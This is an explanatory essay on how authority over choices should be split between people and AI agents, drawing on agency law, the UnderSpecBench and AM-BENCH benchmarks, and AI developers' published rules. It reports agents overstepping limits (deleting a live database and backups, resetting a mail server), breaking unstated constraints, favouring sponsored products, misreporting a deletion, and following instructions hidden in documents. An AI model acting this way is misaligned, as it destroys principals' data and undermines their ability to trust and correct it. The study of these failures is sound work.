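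Some people would be worse off if an AI insisted that they use their own words. An owner writing in a second language may feel that the AI's letter says what they mean and that their own draft doesn't. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study often gave that reason for preferring the AI's paragraph. Under the rule, the owner has the right to choose the words, which includes the right to leave them to the AI. The AI should then settle the facts and the admission of blame with the owner before drafting, and point out any sentence that goes further than the owner did.

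## Agents that act and the limits of their authority

Writing two drafts of an apology that express the same idea changes nothing outside the document, and the bakery's owner can send one and throw the other away. But when an agent acts, its choice of method can have effects that outlast the task. Two ways of reaching the same goal may spend different amounts of money, expose different data or delete different files. Copyright law doesn't help here, because a court comparing two plays has no reason to consider how writing them affected anyone else.

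### Freeing up space on a server

Suppose the manager who wanted the export button now asks an AI to "free up space on the server". The disk is almost full, and freeing 50 gigabytes (GB) would be enough for several months. The AI finds five ways to do this.

| Method | Space gained | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files and compress old logs | 60 GB | Some programs run slowly for an hour |
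| Delete last year's backups | 200 GB | Nobody can restore last year's records |
| Move scanned customer contracts to an outside storage service | 120 GB | Another company holds customers' data and charges $40 a month |
| Rent a larger disk | 500 GB | The company pays $60 a month |
| Delete the design team's videos | 300 GB | The designers lose their work |

The goal is to have enough free space, the five methods are the means, and the last column lists their side effects. All five methods reach the goal, so an AI that considered only the goal would treat them as equivalent. It might even prefer to delete the videos, because that frees more space than any other deletion.

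The same-job test still works if the results it compares include side effects. The manager would not accept 50 GB of free space with the backups gone as a substitute for the same space with the backups intact, so the choice between them isn't the AI's. If the AI only reported the loss afterwards, it would be too late for the manager to choose.

Agents have already caused losses like these. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent deleted the live database and backups in 2026 at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, but its instruction didn't confine it to that environment. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent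 reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. That agent apparently knew what to delete but chose far too broad a method, whereas the PocketOS agent acted on the wrong database.

### Guessing the target

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents make such mistakes. It contains 69 tasks from the work of building and running software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each is modelled on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool, and has one correct action. The researchers kept the task and its environment the same and varied the instruction in three respects:

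- *intent*, or how clearly the instruction states what to do, at four levels
- *target*, or how precisely it identifies the thing to act on, at four levels from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates
- *blast radius*, or how far a mistake would spread, at two levels: a contained system, or a shared or live one where nobody could undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The instruction "Free up space on the server" is vague about both intent and target, since the AI can't tell from it whether to delete, move or buy anything, or which files it may touch.

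The agents could run commands without getting approval for each one. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action (*I*), acted on a wrong target (*W*), or gone beyond the necessary scope (*O*), for example with a command that deleted too much. The two main outcomes are

safe success = *I* ∧ ¬*W* ∧ ¬*O*

overstep = *W* ∨ *O*

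An agent that deletes the right file and also the one next to it has therefore overstepped, although it completed the task.

The researchers tested three models in three *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that runs its commands and returns the results. The table gives percentages of all runs.

| Harness | Model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
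| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

When the agents acted, they overstepped 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe successes and oversteps, because it acted in 83.0% of runs.

Vagueness about the target had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction fully named the target to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the target, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the intent had a smaller effect, with safe successes falling from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can often infer what to do with a file when it is clear which file the user means.

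The steep fall is partly a result of the design. If "the old one" fits several files, an agent that guesses will often be wrong, however capable it is. So the figures measure the agents' willingness to guess more than their skill. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and newer ones have surpassed them, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. These figures combine clear and vague instructions. An agent may be right to carry out a clear instruction on a live system, but when the instruction is vague, greater danger is a reason to ask.

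The kind of system also mattered. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing lists of work, but in 59.8% on deployment and network traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend because it is based on few tasks. They attribute the differences to whether an action changes one object or a mechanism that many things share. On the manager's server, deleting one old log affects one file. Shortening how long the server keeps logs would also free space, but other teams' future logs would then be deleted sooner too.

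### Why danger prompts so few questions

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the pattern differed for intent and danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, and 49.6% when it was vaguest. It asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and 47.1% on shared or live ones.

Ji and colleagues suggest that when an instruction is missing a target, the agent can ask a question that the user can answer. If it knows it should delete a branch and sees three that fit, it can ask which one. When the intent is very vague, the agent has nothing definite to ask about, so it guesses or stops. A larger blast radius signals danger, but there is no obvious missing detail for the user to supply.

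In the dangerous case, the agent lacks permission, but it can ask for it. It might write, "This would permanently delete our only backups from last year. May I go ahead?" Such questions have to be rare enough for people to read them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has approved fifty of them may not read the next one carefully.

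The harness affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. But the model overstepped about equally often in both harnesses, so it doesn't seem to have asked the extra questions in cases where it would otherwise have guessed wrong.

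### Completing the task and breaking a rule

A principal can also leave out what the agent must not do. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. For each task, they wrote a complete instruction and six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do or read) were either ambiguous or missing.

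The study tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times on each task version, for 20,160 runs in total. Each task came with the tools it needed and with restricted tools that gave access to protected information or did things outside the task's limits. *Completion* means the agent produced the required result by the required steps, *compliance* means it broke none of the task's constraints, and *success* means both.

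| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. Someone who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. In the folder task, for instance, an agent could set all the permissions correctly and still fail because it had opened a forbidden source of passwords.

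Not all of this should be called disobedience, since the evaluators applied rules that the agents had never seen. A careful person might guess that a password store is off limits, but not which of two ordinary-looking tools the principal had ruled out. The compliance rate doesn't separate these cases. The 98.7% for complete instructions is more encouraging, because it suggests that one sentence, such as "don't touch the backups", would prevent many violations if the principal thought to include it.

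The agents seldom asked about the missing constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues gave no answers to questions during the runs, but estimated what full answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run containing a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction. With *C* = 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* its observed success and *F* that average, the estimate is

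*J*<sup>clar</sup> = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the constraints were. Agents asked about missing constraints in roughly 4% of runs, assuming the runs with questions would otherwise have succeeded about as often as average. An agent can easily finish a task without knowing a constraint, but it can't proceed without a goal. The harness also affected how often agents asked, with those in NullClaw asking in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

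### Authority in agency law

The manager didn't forbid the AI to delete the backups, but that doesn't mean the AI had permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, an agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, given what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done.

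Section 2.02, reprinted in full in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority beyond the principal's words to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". *Express authority* covers what the principal tells the agent to do, and *implied authority* covers these additional acts. For example, someone who hires an agent to drive a package across the country also gives the agent implied authority to buy petrol on the way.

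According to Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the law deals with underspecified instructions through implied authority. In their example, a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight, by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. Because the principal hasn't named a carrier, the agent may choose one within the spending limit, and may reasonably choose the courier if the post has been unreliable lately. If the agent spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

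Courts have had to decide how far implied authority reaches. *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009) concerned a man who signed his elderly mother's nursing home admission papers, including an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that she had authorised him to sign only the documents the home required for admission, according to the trade publication McKnight's. An AI that signs up for online storage could similarly exceed its authority by accepting every optional term on the form.

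Under Section 2.02, an agent that knows what the principal means by a word should use that meaning. Otherwise, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about. So if the manager has always used "free up space" to mean deleting temporary files, the AI should read it that way, even if other managers mean something broader.

The agent has to apply this standard at the moment it decides how to act. Suppose the manager approves deleting old logs on Monday, and on Tuesday a customer sues the company over events recorded in them. An AI that knows about the lawsuit should no longer assume on Wednesday that it may delete the logs. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

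Kolt applies these rules to an AI that a user has told to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to advertise it, so the AI must use discretion. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that delegated power can serve more purposes than the principal allows. For example, a manager may give an AI an administrator's password for a small job, but the same password may let it erase the server.

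Kolt adds that a human agent must sometimes ask for clarification, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more readily. UnderSpecBench results suggest that uncertainty alone may not be enough, since agents didn't ask the most questions when the intent was vaguest. The agent also has to recognise which actions need permission.

### Loyalty, obedience, care and disclosure

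An act can fall within an agent's authority and still be wrong. A human agent owes the principal several duties, and four of them are directly relevant to the server.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | What this would mean on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit | Don't pick a storage service because the AI's maker profits from it |
| Obedience | Stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions | Leave the backups alone if the manager said so |
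| Care | Show the competence normal for such work | Look inside a folder before deleting it |
| Disclosure | Report facts the principal would want to know | Mention that the disk will fill up again in a few months |

Loyalty covers cases that no one could foresee when writing instructions. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI finds two offers, at $425 and $450, and takes the more expensive one because the company behind the AI has a deal with that seller. The purchase is under the limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The same-job test would reveal the problem only if someone told the user about both prices. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected the duty of loyalty because they usually consider only the user and the agent, not the company that supplies the agent.

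### Whether an AI can fill the legal role

Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense. Agency law assumes that one principal directs one agent, but several parties shape an AI's behaviour, including the company that trained the model, the developer who built the product around it and the user. Anyone who can put text in front of the AI may influence it too, because the AI may follow an instruction hidden in a document as if it came from the user.

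They also argue that AI agents can't reliably fulfil any of the four duties. On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, they describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session. A manager who reads "I deleted only temporary files" should therefore check the server's record of deletions.

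Care requires consistency, and results from AM-Bench support Cheong and colleagues' doubts that AI agents are consistent. When given incomplete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases, but all three times in only 11.0%. An agent that cleaned up the server safely last month might not do so this month. On obedience, Cheong and colleagues cite studies in which models missed the user's constraints, and others in which models followed instructions they should have refused.

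Finally, a human agent who breaks these duties may lose money, work or freedom. An AI has none of these, so the threat of liability can't deter it. It is also hard to establish which of the companies behind an AI caused a mistake.

These are good reasons not to treat an AI as a legal agent or expect the law's usual protections when using one, but weaker reasons against borrowing the law's account of authority. Riedl and Desai accept that software isn't equivalent to a human agent, but think the law can still inform good practice. Some limits also work without fear of punishment. An AI can't spend $150 with a payment card that has a $100 limit. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system should block destructive commands, or require outside confirmation, regardless of what the model is trying to do. The manager could likewise give the AI an account that can read the backups but not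 delete them.

However, a technical limit works only if someone has thought of it beforehand. Cheong and colleagues point out that without a human agent's judgement, each duty becomes a specification that the principal or the provider has to write in advance. Instructions can't cover everything, so in cases nobody foresaw, the AI still has to judge what its principal has implied, and the benchmarks suggest that it often does this badly. A principal should therefore treat an AI's implied authority as narrower than a competent employee's, especially for irreversible acts. The AI will then ask more questions, and a problem such as a full disk will occasionally go unfixed while it waits for an answer.

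### Effects on people outside the task

An agent that exceeds its authority can still bind its principal. Under the Restatement, an agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. DeMott, in *Defining agency and its scope*, notes that private limits on an agent's authority don't bind outsiders who are unaware of them. So if the company tells a storage provider that its AI handles purchases, and the AI then agrees to a two-year contract, the company may have to honour it. The manager's private instruction to rent by the month would be no defence if the provider didn't know about it.

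Other people may suffer the loss even when the principal agrees to the act. The design team's videos belong to another department, and the manager may have no right to delete them. Under a related rule on legal capacity in the Restatement, individuals can act through an agent only if they could have acted in person. A manager can't gain power over the designers' work by delegating the deletion to an AI.

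Asking the manager isn't always enough. If the AI asks, "May I delete the videos in this folder?", the manager may say yes without knowing whose they are. The AI should first find out who owns them, then either name the owner when it asks the manager or ask the owner instead.

### A condition on effects

The sorting procedure needs an added condition: a choice counts as expression only if its effects stay within what the principal authorised and may authorise. Let *E*(*x*) be the set of effects of option *x*, *P* the effects that the principal has authorised, expressly or by implication, and *M* the effects that the principal may authorise. The AI may choose *x* only if

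*E*(*x*) ⊆ *P* ∩ *M*.

A manager who speaks for a company can authorize only what the law allows and the company lets that manager decide. If a task would have an effect that the manager could authorize but hasn't, the AI should ask. If the effect is outside the manager's authority, the manager's approval isn't enough.

| Method | Has the manager authorised the effects? | May the manager authorise them? | What the AI does |
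|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files and compress old logs | Yes, by implication | Yes | Proceeds and reports |
| Delete last year's backups | No | Yes, unless the company must keep them | Asks, after checking for such a duty |
| Move customer contracts to outside storage | No | Only if privacy law and company policy allow it | Checks both before asking |
| Rent a larger disk | No | Yes, within the manager's budget | Asks, and gives the price |
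| Delete the design team's videos | No | No | Leaves them alone |

The AI should apply this condition before it counts the workable options. Otherwise, if deleting the videos were the only way to free 50 GB, it might conclude that the task required deleting them. With the condition applied, no workable option remains, and the AI should return the problem to the manager. Common practice doesn't make such an option acceptable either. Even if many administrators delete backups after a year, the AI shouldn't do so if this company has promised its customers to keep them for three.

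The condition has to cover the whole series of actions, because small effects add up. With a limit of $100, an AI could make three purchases of $40 that are each acceptable alone but together exceed the limit by $20.

Permission to do a task implicitly covers its ordinary effects. Without this implied authority, an AI could never act, because it can't list every effect of an action in advance. Someone who asks for more disk space has accepted that the work will use some electricity and slow the server a little. Effects that the AI can't predict are harder. If it finds a 70 GB folder called "old_stuff" and can't tell what the files are or who uses them, it has no basis for saying that the principal has authorized the effects of deleting them.

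In that case, the AI can look for an action whose effects it does know. The usual precaution is to move the files to a recycling folder, but this frees no space if the folder is on the same disk. The AI could instead copy the files to another disk that the company owns, check that the copies open, and only then delete the originals. Even this may break a program that reads them from the old folder, so the AI should check what has opened the folder recently. If it still can't tell, it can free the 50 GB from the temporary files and logs, leave "old_stuff" where it is, and ask the manager whose it is.

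## Other rules for dividing choices, tried on the same cases

Lawyers, judges, economists, philosophers and AI companies have proposed ways to divide decisions between the person who wants a result and whoever works on it. If one of their rules assigns choices just as well as the copyright-based procedure but in fewer steps, a principal should use that rule instead.

Three choices from earlier tasks can be used to compare the rules: which columns to put in the manager's customer export, what tone to use in the bakery's apology for the collapsed wedding cake, and whether to delete last year's backups to free up space on the server. Under the procedure, the AI picks the columns and reports which it picked. It leaves the apology's tone to the owner, who may hand that choice back, and it asks before deleting the backups.

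### Objectives for the client, means for the lawyer

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which most American states have adopted in some form. Under Rule 1.2(a), the client decides the objectives of a case, and the lawyer must consult the client about the means. The lawyer may also do whatever the client has impliedly authorised, as an agent may in agency law. This division reflects the fact that clients know what they want from a dispute, while lawyers know how to pursue it, such as by questioning a witness.

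The drafters listed four objectives that are always the client's to decide: whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial, and whether to testify. In a comment on the rule, they added that lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to other people, although both depend on the means used.

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a lawyer and a client disagreed about which kind of choice they faced. Robert McCoy was on trial for murdering three members of his estranged wife's family and insisted that he had been out of the state. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming. Over McCoy's objections, English told the jury that McCoy had killed them, hoping that jurors would spare his life, but they sentenced him to death.

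English treated avoiding execution as the objective and the admission as a means. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, held that maintaining one's innocence can be an objective in itself. A defendant might care most about not admitting to killing his family, or might prefer a small chance of freedom to life in prison. The Court ordered a new trial without asking whether another defence would have changed the verdict. Similarly, in the bakery example, the AI could pick the right charity and still take a decision that belonged to the owner.

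McCoy had also objected. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer explained a similar plan to a client who wouldn't respond, and the Court allowed the lawyer to go ahead. A principal who hears about a choice and says nothing is in a weaker position than one who objects. But an unread note at the end of an AI's work is not much like a lawyer explaining a plan in person, so an AI shouldn't treat silence after such a note as consent to anything serious.

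The tone of the apology raises the same problem as McCoy's defence. It is a means if the owner wants the couple to come back, and an objective if the owner wants to accept the blame whether or not the couple forgives the bakery. Nobody can tell which from the letter alone, so an AI needs something like the same-job test to apply the rule.

### Important subjects and details

Another way to divide choices is by importance. In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), the Supreme Court considered whether a Kentucky law restricting how creditors could collect debts applied to federal court judgments. Chief Justice Marshall held that it didn't, and that Congress could let the federal courts adjust their own collection procedures. He reasoned that a legislature must settle important subjects itself but may let others "fill up the details".

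This suits anyone who has to answer for a result but has little time. Voters can remove legislators who make bad laws, but no legislature could write every court's timetable. Similarly, the company will blame the manager if customers' addresses leak, but the manager can't supervise every line of code.

Marshall admitted that nobody had drawn the line exactly, and Hand made a similar admission a century later about the line between idea and expression. It is also hard to tell in advance which choices are important. The order of columns in a file looks like a detail until another team's spreadsheet depends on it.

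Even when the AI can tell that a choice is important, the principal may have nothing to decide. The export's encoding is important, for example, but there is already a customary one to use. A rule based on importance alone would still send that choice to the manager.

### Gaps filled from shared norms

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and courts can't verify some of what happens. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

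Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and since the reward doesn't depend on vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, knowing that an employer or a court would treat care for property as part of the job. They conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to fill gaps using a community's norms and institutions.

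Shared norms cover more than the rule about customary choices, which depends only on what the principal knows or would accept. They also protect people outside the task. An AI that followed them would leave the design team's videos alone because they belong to someone else, without needing a special condition on effects.

Norms don't determine whether the apology should be warm or formal, though. Most people would expect it to admit the mistake and be polite, but either kind of letter can do both. Norms can also work against the principal, as with the hotel's customary cancellation clause.

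### Values, accuracy and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should let an AI decide at all. They point out that people often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. Whether this is sensible depends on how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its *reach* (the options and problems it has access to).

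Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values. Let *S* be whatever option the agent would choose, and let *E*<sub>π</sub> be an average calculated with the principal's own beliefs. The principal should be willing to hand over any decision at all only if

*E*<sub>π</sub>[*S*] ≥ *E*<sub>π</sub>[*O*]

for every option *O* in every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is equivalent to *total trust*. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal must come to expect at least *t* too:

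*E*<sub>π</sub>[*X* | *E*<sub>agent</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

Few people trust anyone that much about everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the agent's values may also differ from the principal's. When the range of possible acts is rich enough, the principal can hand over every decision only if the principal would agree with the agent's ranking of those acts after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. This is another reason to doubt the rule that the principal states a goal and the AI decides everything else, because that rule hands over nearly every decision in the task.

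Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, an underconfident forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. The principal, who has no idea about the weather, may get the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Whatever the ticket costs, the principal does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide as by deciding without the forecast. But at 90 cents, the forecaster would turn down a ticket that the principal would want to buy after hearing the forecast. The principal can therefore delegate this decision without trusting the forecaster completely.

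In another example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. On her own she would open it, for an average of 2. Bob can first look inside a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If Bob shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value every amount at 4 more than Alice does or at 3 less, so letting him decide gives her an average of only about 1.92. The loss from his different values slightly outweighs the gain from his better information, so she should decide for herself.

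To include reach, Herrmann and colleagues score each decision-maker by

*score* = *losses* − *gains*,

where losses include good opportunities missed and a lower score is better. If Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open those and two better ones, she scores −0.11 and he scores −1.57, although they have the same beliefs and values. Greater reach can also make things worse. An AI with an administrator's password can delete the backups, and one without it can't.

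Suppose that deleting backups correctly saves the manager $60 and deleting them wrongly costs $10,000. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the manager loses about $41 per decision on average. At 99.9%, the manager gains about $50 and might reasonably decide to let the AI handle old backups from then on. Herrmann and colleagues' calculation helps a principal decide how much authority to grant, but the AI can't use it to give itself permission, because it has to work out how much authority it already has.

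### Choices where neither option is better

All these calculations assume that the principal would rank the options if they knew enough. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang denies that this is always possible. In what she calls a *hard choice*, people can compare two options but find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

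Philosophers often use a small improvement to argue that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose the bakery's owner compares a warm apology, *W*, with a formal one, *F*, and finds neither better. Rewriting a clumsy sentence in the warm letter gives a better version, *W*<sup>+</sup>. If *W* and *F* had been equally good, *W*<sup>+</sup> would be better than *F*, yet the owner may still find neither *W*<sup>+</sup> nor *F* better. An AI that gives each letter a single score can't represent this, because if *W* and *F* have the same score, any improvement to *W* puts it ahead.

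Chang distinguishes having options on a par from merely being unsure which is better, which is how a sceptic might describe the owner's situation. Someone choosing between two unknowns may flip a coin, but she thinks two options being on a par never justifies doing so. She therefore wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and bring a person in.

Chang's team at Oxford is building simple models that work like this. In an example from Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, software ranks job candidates by an employer's criteria. When two candidates are on a par, the software flags them, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most for the post. The committee's decision also shapes later rankings. The project was planned as one year of work with toy models, so it can't yet show how reliably an AI would recognise a hard choice in an ordinary task.

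If Chang is right, the comparison for deciding whether to ask has a gap. It relies on *p*, the chance that the AI picks wrongly, but if the two letters are on a par, there is no right answer for the AI to predict, even from ten years of the owner's letters. The owner settles the matter by deciding what kind of apology to stand behind, which is a better reason to involve the owner than the chance of a mistake.

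Parity is a poor guide to most other choices. Two descriptions of a lemon cake might be on a par, but the owner would still be annoyed to be asked to choose between them. Chang's objection to coin flips leaves some room for the AI to just pick one to save time, because it concerns how the options relate to each other, not outside reasons. Conversely, it may be clear to the AI that deleting the backups is better, so it faces no hard choice, but it still needs permission.

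### Authority and responsibility together

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, researchers at Google DeepMind propose matching the amount of control to the task. They define delegation as a series of decisions that hands over authority and responsibility along with the work. They describe tasks by eleven characteristics, including how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to check, and whether it is reversible. Sending an email calls for stricter safeguards than drafting one because sending can't be undone.

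The researchers apply these characteristics to tasks, but the characteristics work at least as well for single choices. The manager can check the export's columns at a glance and change them tomorrow. But nobody can restore deleted backups, and someone checking the deletion may find nothing wrong until last year's records are needed.

Tying authority to responsibility also helps with the backups. The manager can give an AI the power to delete them but can't make it answer to the company afterwards. The manager will be responsible either way, so the manager should decide whether to delete them.

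The paper also covers delegation through several AIs, which the copyright-based procedure leaves out because it assumes one principal and one AI. Organisation theorists use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. Suppose the manager asks an AI to free up space, that AI tells a second to remove old files, and the second tells a third to empty a folder. Each instruction looks harmless, and the third AI doesn't know that the folder holds the only backups. The researchers want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or refer it to a human. In a chain like this, the first AI should also pass on the limits of its own authority, because the others can't learn them any other way.

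### What AI developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals in ways the instruction hasn't "directly stated or logically dictated". A model may disagree with a user while remaining "respectful of the user's final decisions".

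OpenAI tells models to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and mention the assumption. If someone wants a Valentine's card for their husband, it should first ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If someone wants old promotional emails deleted, it should suggest archiving them so the user can get them back. These responses are similar to reporting on the columns, asking about the apology and being cautious with the backups.

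OpenAI also requires a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement about which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The model may not go beyond the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its plan, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections.

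One message of this kind can cover many choices. Under the earlier estimates for the customer export, two reports and two separate questions took an expected 16.5 minutes. If a single question takes five minutes and each further item adds one minute, a message covering all four choices takes eight minutes. The saving disappears if the manager approves the list without reading it, which is more likely when the list is long.

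OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their abilities. The notes list other small edits but no change to the rules on delegation.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Anthropic explains that rules are predictable but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it reserves absolute rules for a few especially dangerous acts. It wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". In the constitution itself, Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and to take special care before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile.

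In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues for writing down more rules on the grounds that a model can't work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values, and that published rules let people see and dispute those trade-offs. The two companies differ less in practice than this suggests, since OpenAI also uses overridable defaults and expects models to exercise judgment. Both admit that their models don't always behave as intended.

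Any set of principles still leaves gaps. During training, people or other models often have to rank two outputs even when the principles conflict or don't settle which is better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion* and warn that the rankers may use it arbitrarily. They also found that models trained on the rankings developed their own ways of prioritising the principles.

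In the apology, the AI might write "we built the supports badly" to be honest, or something gentler to be kind. If the owner hasn't said whether honesty or kindness matters more, the AI's preference may come from how strangers ranked unrelated outputs months earlier. The choice would then not belong to the owner or, in any useful sense, to the AI. This is a good reason for an AI to disclose how it resolved such a conflict, although it may not know that its training inclined it one way.

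### The three cases side by side

The table applies each rule to the three choices, assuming the manager and the owner have given no further instructions and the AI has found no policy on backups.

| Rule | Columns of the export | Tone of the apology | Last year's backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and means | AI, after consulting the manager | Owner if the tone is an objective, otherwise AI after consulting | AI consults, and defers on cost and harm to others |
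| Importance and detail | AI | Owner if the letter matters enough | Manager |
| Shared norms | AI follows usual practice | Norms require an admission but leave the tone open | AI keeps them unless deletion is clearly acceptable |
| Values, accuracy and reach | AI if its choices are good enough on average | Owner, unless the AI predicts the owner's wishes well | Manager, unless the AI is almost never wrong |
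| Parity | AI, unless two layouts are on a par | Owner if two tones are on a par | Manager only if the options are on a par |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | AI, since the choice is easy to check and undo | Owner specifies the values | Manager approves |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | AI states its assumptions | AI asks for details first | AI asks, or suggests a reversible method |
| Anthropic's constitution | AI uses judgment | AI uses judgment and respects the owner's wishes | AI pauses for confirmation |
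| Copyright-based procedure | AI chooses and reports | Owner chooses, or hands the choice back | AI asks, after checking for a duty to keep them |

Every rule lets the AI do most of the work on the columns, and most also stop it from deleting the backups on its own. The two that don't stop it are the calculation of values, accuracy and reach, and the rule about parity. An AI that applied either one to itself could delete the backups whenever it was confident enough that deletion was better, because both rules compare how good the options are and leave out whether the AI has permission to choose.

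The rules differ most about the apology. Those based on finding a correct answer, either in usual practice or in a prediction of what the owner wants, give the AI a larger role as it becomes better informed. Chang's rule and the decision in *McCoy* leave the choice to the owner for reasons that would still hold if the AI's predictions improved. The copyright-based procedure gives the same result, but only because it has a revised rule for writing. Its original rule left expression to the AI, which would have let the AI choose the apology's tone.

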